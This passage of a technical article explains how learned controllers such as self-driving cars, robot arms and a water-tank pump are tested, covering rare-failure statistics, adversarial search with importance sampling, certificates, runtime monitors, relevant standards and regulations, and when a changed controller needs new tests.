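That evidence should include some conditions beyond the permitted limit, tested where a failure would do no harm. If the simulated limit is wrong, conditions just inside it may be dangerous. The J-turn testers drove their real car only where the simulation predicted success. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* describes real trials in the low-acceptance regions as a step towards justifying deployment.

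### Why random variants seldom expose rare disasters

The 400 clean runs support a claim of at most about one overflow in 130 runs, but some accidents have to be far rarer than that. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated car that crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 metres. A tester who ran a million random drives would have only a 15% chance of seeing a crash.

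Estimating the rate takes even more. To get a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% around a small failure rate p, a tester needs about

n = (1.645 / 0.3)² / p

independent runs, which is enough to see about 30 failures. For this car, n is 190 million.

Testers look for failures deliberately. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Accepting or certifying a controller requires the probability estimate, which a tool that finds failures quickly may not provide.

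### Adversarial search and importance sampling

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) presents an early method for finding failures in learned policies. It reports that random testing could miss failures even when it used as much computing as training had. The method instead trains a second network to predict which situations would make the policy fail. A finished policy fails too rarely to supply enough examples, so the predictor learns from weaker versions of the policy, such as those from earlier in training. The tester then generates many situations, ranks them by predicted risk and runs the finished policy in the riskiest ones.

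A search guided by a failure predictor succeeds if it finds one situation in which the controller fails. Estimating the failure rate is harder, because the estimate must also account for failures in situations that the predictor ranks as safe.

To turn a biased search into an estimate, testers use importance sampling. They draw situations from a distribution S that favours risky ones, and then weight each failure by how much more often S produces that situation than the original distribution P does:

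estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ P(x_i) / S(x_i), summed over the failed runs

Suppose one tank in 1,000 has a sticking gauge. The tester runs 1,000 tanks and gives half of them sticking gauges. 100 of those 500 tanks overflow, and none of the others do. The raw overflow rate is 10%, but each overflow has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.02%.

A single overflow could change that estimate a lot. One in a tank with a working gauge would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%. If some kind of tank overflows but S never produces it, the estimate would be too low however many runs the tester made.

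The usual binomial bounds don't apply to weighted failures, as Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They derive another upper bound, which holds with confidence 1 − β:

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

Z is the estimated rate, V is the variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. Drawing a fixed share of the situations from the original distribution keeps W small. In the tank example, W is 2 and the 95% bound is about 1.7%, far above the estimate of 0.02%. It is also looser than the 0.3% bound that 1,000 ordinary runs without an overflow would give. The method is more useful with larger samples. In a simulated braking task, its bound approached the true failure rate faster than the binomial bound did.

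### Adversarial traffic on the road

Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole drives. The surrounding cars normally behave like those in recorded traffic. At certain moments, a trained network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. If real drivers would make that move once in 10,000 such moments and the network makes it once in 10, the drive's weight is multiplied by 1/1,000, the ratio of the two probabilities. A crash is weighted by the product of these ratios over all the time steps in the drive.

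Most moments in traffic are uneventful, so the network at first had little to learn from. Feng and colleagues removed these moments from its training data, which made up 99.3% of all time steps in one experiment. The crash rate in the adversarial traffic was about 20,000 times the rate in normal traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed overall and for separate types of crash.

The table shows how many tests each approach needed for an estimate within about 30%. The real car, a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving system Autoware, drove on two test tracks among virtual vehicles.

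| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 metres, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated highway, 25 kilometres, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 |

An estimate from 156 tests depends heavily on whether the network has learned all the important ways to cause a crash. When Feng and colleagues trained one version of the network on data from its own changing behaviour, it caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. The method also varies only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so it gives no estimate for crashes in fog, for example. Its estimated rates are only as accurate as its model of normal traffic.

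### What failure search can do in 2026

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The planner is rule-based, not learned, but the test treats it as a black box, so the same search would work on a learned policy.

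Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. Adaptive stress testing rewards a reinforcement-learning program for causing collisions through errors that are as likely as possible. It caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 episodes. A second method trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce dangerous patterns of error. It caused nine collisions in 300 episodes.

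Neither result measures how often the controller would crash. Adaptive stress testing found many collisions, but they followed one similar pattern and required much less likely sensor errors. The diffusion model found more varied collisions, with errors about as likely as random ones. These likelihoods are based on an assumed limit on sensor error, because Warner and colleagues did not measure a real sensor's errors.

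Before counting a collision against the controller, testers also need to check whether it could have been avoided. In four of the diffusion model's nine collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it can to avoid the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Engineers can work on fixing those errors, but a company deciding whether to use the truck would still need to know how often such errors occur on the road.

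Researchers are trying to combine the two jobs. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, steering a diffusion model towards failures is a form of importance sampling.

### Certificates: measuring progress on unseen tasks

*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes a measure that, unlike a pass rate, shows at which step a run went wrong. It applies to ordered families of tasks in which a controller has to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. In one family, a car drives around an obstacle, and its starting point and goal both shift by one unit with each task.

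The certificate is a function that assigns a number to each combination of state and task, rather like a countdown to the goal. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It is never negative in safe states along the demonstration runs.
2. It falls at every step of a successful run until the car reaches the goal.
3. Its value at the end of one task is higher than at the start of the next, so the countdown continues across tasks.
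4. It is negative in every unsafe state.

A neural network learns this function from a planner's runs on the first four or five tasks, including some runs that end in a collision. The testers then run each policy on later tasks and count the states where the function's values break a condition. If the values along five states are 10, 8, 9, 6 and 3, the rise from 8 to 9 is one violation, so the violation rate is 20%. After a collision, every remaining step counts as a violation.

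Subramanian and colleagues compared about ten learning algorithms on a simulated car and two robot arms, with 15 unseen tasks for the car and 6 for each arm. They repeated each experiment ten times. In every experiment, policies with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Some runs with obstacles had violation rates above 90%. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, so it is hard to judge how well a violation rate would distinguish two fairly similar policies.

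Part of the agreement between violations and task failures is built in, because a policy that hits an obstacle fails the task and also collects violations for all the remaining steps. The certificate also has to generalise, since its network is trained on the early tasks and is then used to evaluate the later ones. A policy that reached the goal by a safe route unlike the planner's might score worse. The mathematical guarantee covers only the demonstration runs, and the method requires good demonstrations and an environment without randomness.

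The success rate on the unseen tasks is a better criterion than the certificate for deciding whether the controller may be used, and the tester has to run those tasks anyway to count violations. The certificate is more useful afterwards, for finding the step where a failed run stopped making progress.

### What a runtime monitor can catch

The water-tank company permits a gauge lag of up to 5 seconds, but a clogged pipe could increase the lag after installation. A runtime monitor is a program that checks for such changes and switches to a simpler fallback if it detects one. Here, it could measure how long the reading takes to rise after the pump starts, and give control to the float switch if the delay is too long.

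Haider and colleagues tested general-purpose monitors on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. In the training environment, the policy succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes without a dangerous drop. They then made the box larger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, moved it towards the table's edge or made it slide. Dangerous drops occurred in 12 to 68 of 100 episodes, depending on the change.

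One study compared three monitors. The first measures how far the current state is from any state in its records, the second predicts the next few states from the recent sequence, and the third predicts the effect of each action. They scored 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90 respectively on the usual measure of how well a detector separates normal from changed conditions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

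A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. Haider and colleagues replayed each dangerous episode and found the last moment when stopping the arm would have prevented the drop. By that point, the monitors had detected only 52%, 55% and 65% of the preventable drops on average. Their false-alarm rates were 85%, 84% and 81%, largely because they also reacted to changes that the policy could handle.

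Which monitor worked best depended on the change. With the heavy box, the monitor that predicts the effects of actions caught 43% of preventable drops in time, and the monitor that compares single states caught 10%. With the box near the table's edge, the monitor that compares single states caught 92%, and the other caught 75%. No monitor could have prevented most drops of the sliding box, because stopping the arm would have helped in only 27 of 68 cases. The ensemble warnings of Kenton and colleagues had the same problem with timing.

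Frequent false alarms can make a controller useless, and a low error rate per step can still mean a high rate per run. Haider and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it accepted 99% of normal states. If a tank monitor had the same threshold, checked the state every second and made independent errors, it would raise a false alarm in 57% of normal 85-second runs. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share would probably be lower.

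The monitor and its fallback need their own acceptance criterion, covering late warnings, false alarms and what happens after the fallback takes over. A company that allows the controller to operate in a wider range of conditions because it has a monitor should test the controller, monitor and fallback together.

### What official rules require

For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, and its counterpart ISO 21448 covers poor performance without any fault. Haider and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 also covers dangers that designers did not foresee and emphasises continued checks during use. However, the standard is vague about acceptance criteria for specific machine-learning methods. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

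UN Regulation No. 157, a binding approval rule for automated lane keeping, includes a procedure close to a sealed test. It lists the types of test, such as another car cutting in, but the technical service that carries out the tests chooses the specific parameters, so the manufacturer doesn't know the exact speed and distance in advance. This resembles the open design of Whiteson and colleagues, which uses new draws from a known family, so it offers little protection against kinds of events missing from the list.

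The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, is also binding. It requires manufacturers to define the operational design domain, and vehicles to bring themselves to a low-risk state, normally a stop, when they can't continue safely.

In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued a second version of its concept paper on machine learning, a guidance document that left reinforcement learning for a later version. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for comment. The proposal does not bind manufacturers, but it indicates what the agency may require later.

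### When a changed controller needs new tests

A controller needs a new official test whenever the engineers retrain its policy or change its filter for the gauge readings, its monitor threshold or its fallback. The tester can reuse the old environments only if the engineers have seen neither the environments nor any of the results, including whether the first version passed.

Some software changes, such as a faster way to calculate the same commands, shouldn't affect the controller's behaviour. Engineers can check this by feeding recorded inputs to both versions and comparing the commands. If the commands are identical across a broad set of recordings, that is good evidence that the old test results still apply. If any commands differ, the new version needs its own test.

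Widening the permitted conditions can also require a new test. Suppose the company notices that all 31 overflows in the slow-gauge group happened at lags above 7.5 seconds, and it wants to raise the lag limit from 5 seconds to 7.5. It would be choosing the limit after seeing which tanks overflowed, which makes the remaining tanks look safer than they may be. Physics supports the new limit, since a level rising by 4 centimetres a second takes 12.5 seconds to go from 1.5 metres to the rim, and the valve uses 5 of those seconds. But a lag of 7.5 seconds would leave no margin, and the company should confirm any new limit in new tanks.

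The environment can also change while the policy stays the same. A site that installs a stronger pump may fall outside the permitted conditions, in which case the old test no longer supports using the controller there.

### The case against relying on sealed tests

Critics can argue that sealed tests are least informative about the accidents that matter most. Testers cannot include an event that nobody has thought of, and random variants almost never produce a one-in-a-million failure, so a pass might give managers unjustified confidence. Each retrained version also needs another expensive set of environments, and the company might do more good by spending the money on a mechanical cut-off or a simpler controller.

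This is a good argument against treating a pass as sufficient, but many bad controllers fail in ordinary variants. A blocked road was enough to make PlanT 2.0 fail, and one filled line was enough to make Amidar policies fail. A sealed test can reject such controllers before anyone depends on them. Without it, their designers may see only the high training scores.

A cut-off also makes the test more useful, because the controller no longer has to be extremely reliable by itself. Suppose tests support an overflow rate of at most 1% without the cut-off, and the cut-off fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two fail independently, water spills in at most one run in 100,000. Showing that rate by random testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without an overflow, whereas showing the 1% limit takes about 300, plus separate tests of the cut-off. The company still has to check that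 the failures are independent, since a power surge could disable both the controller and the cut-off.
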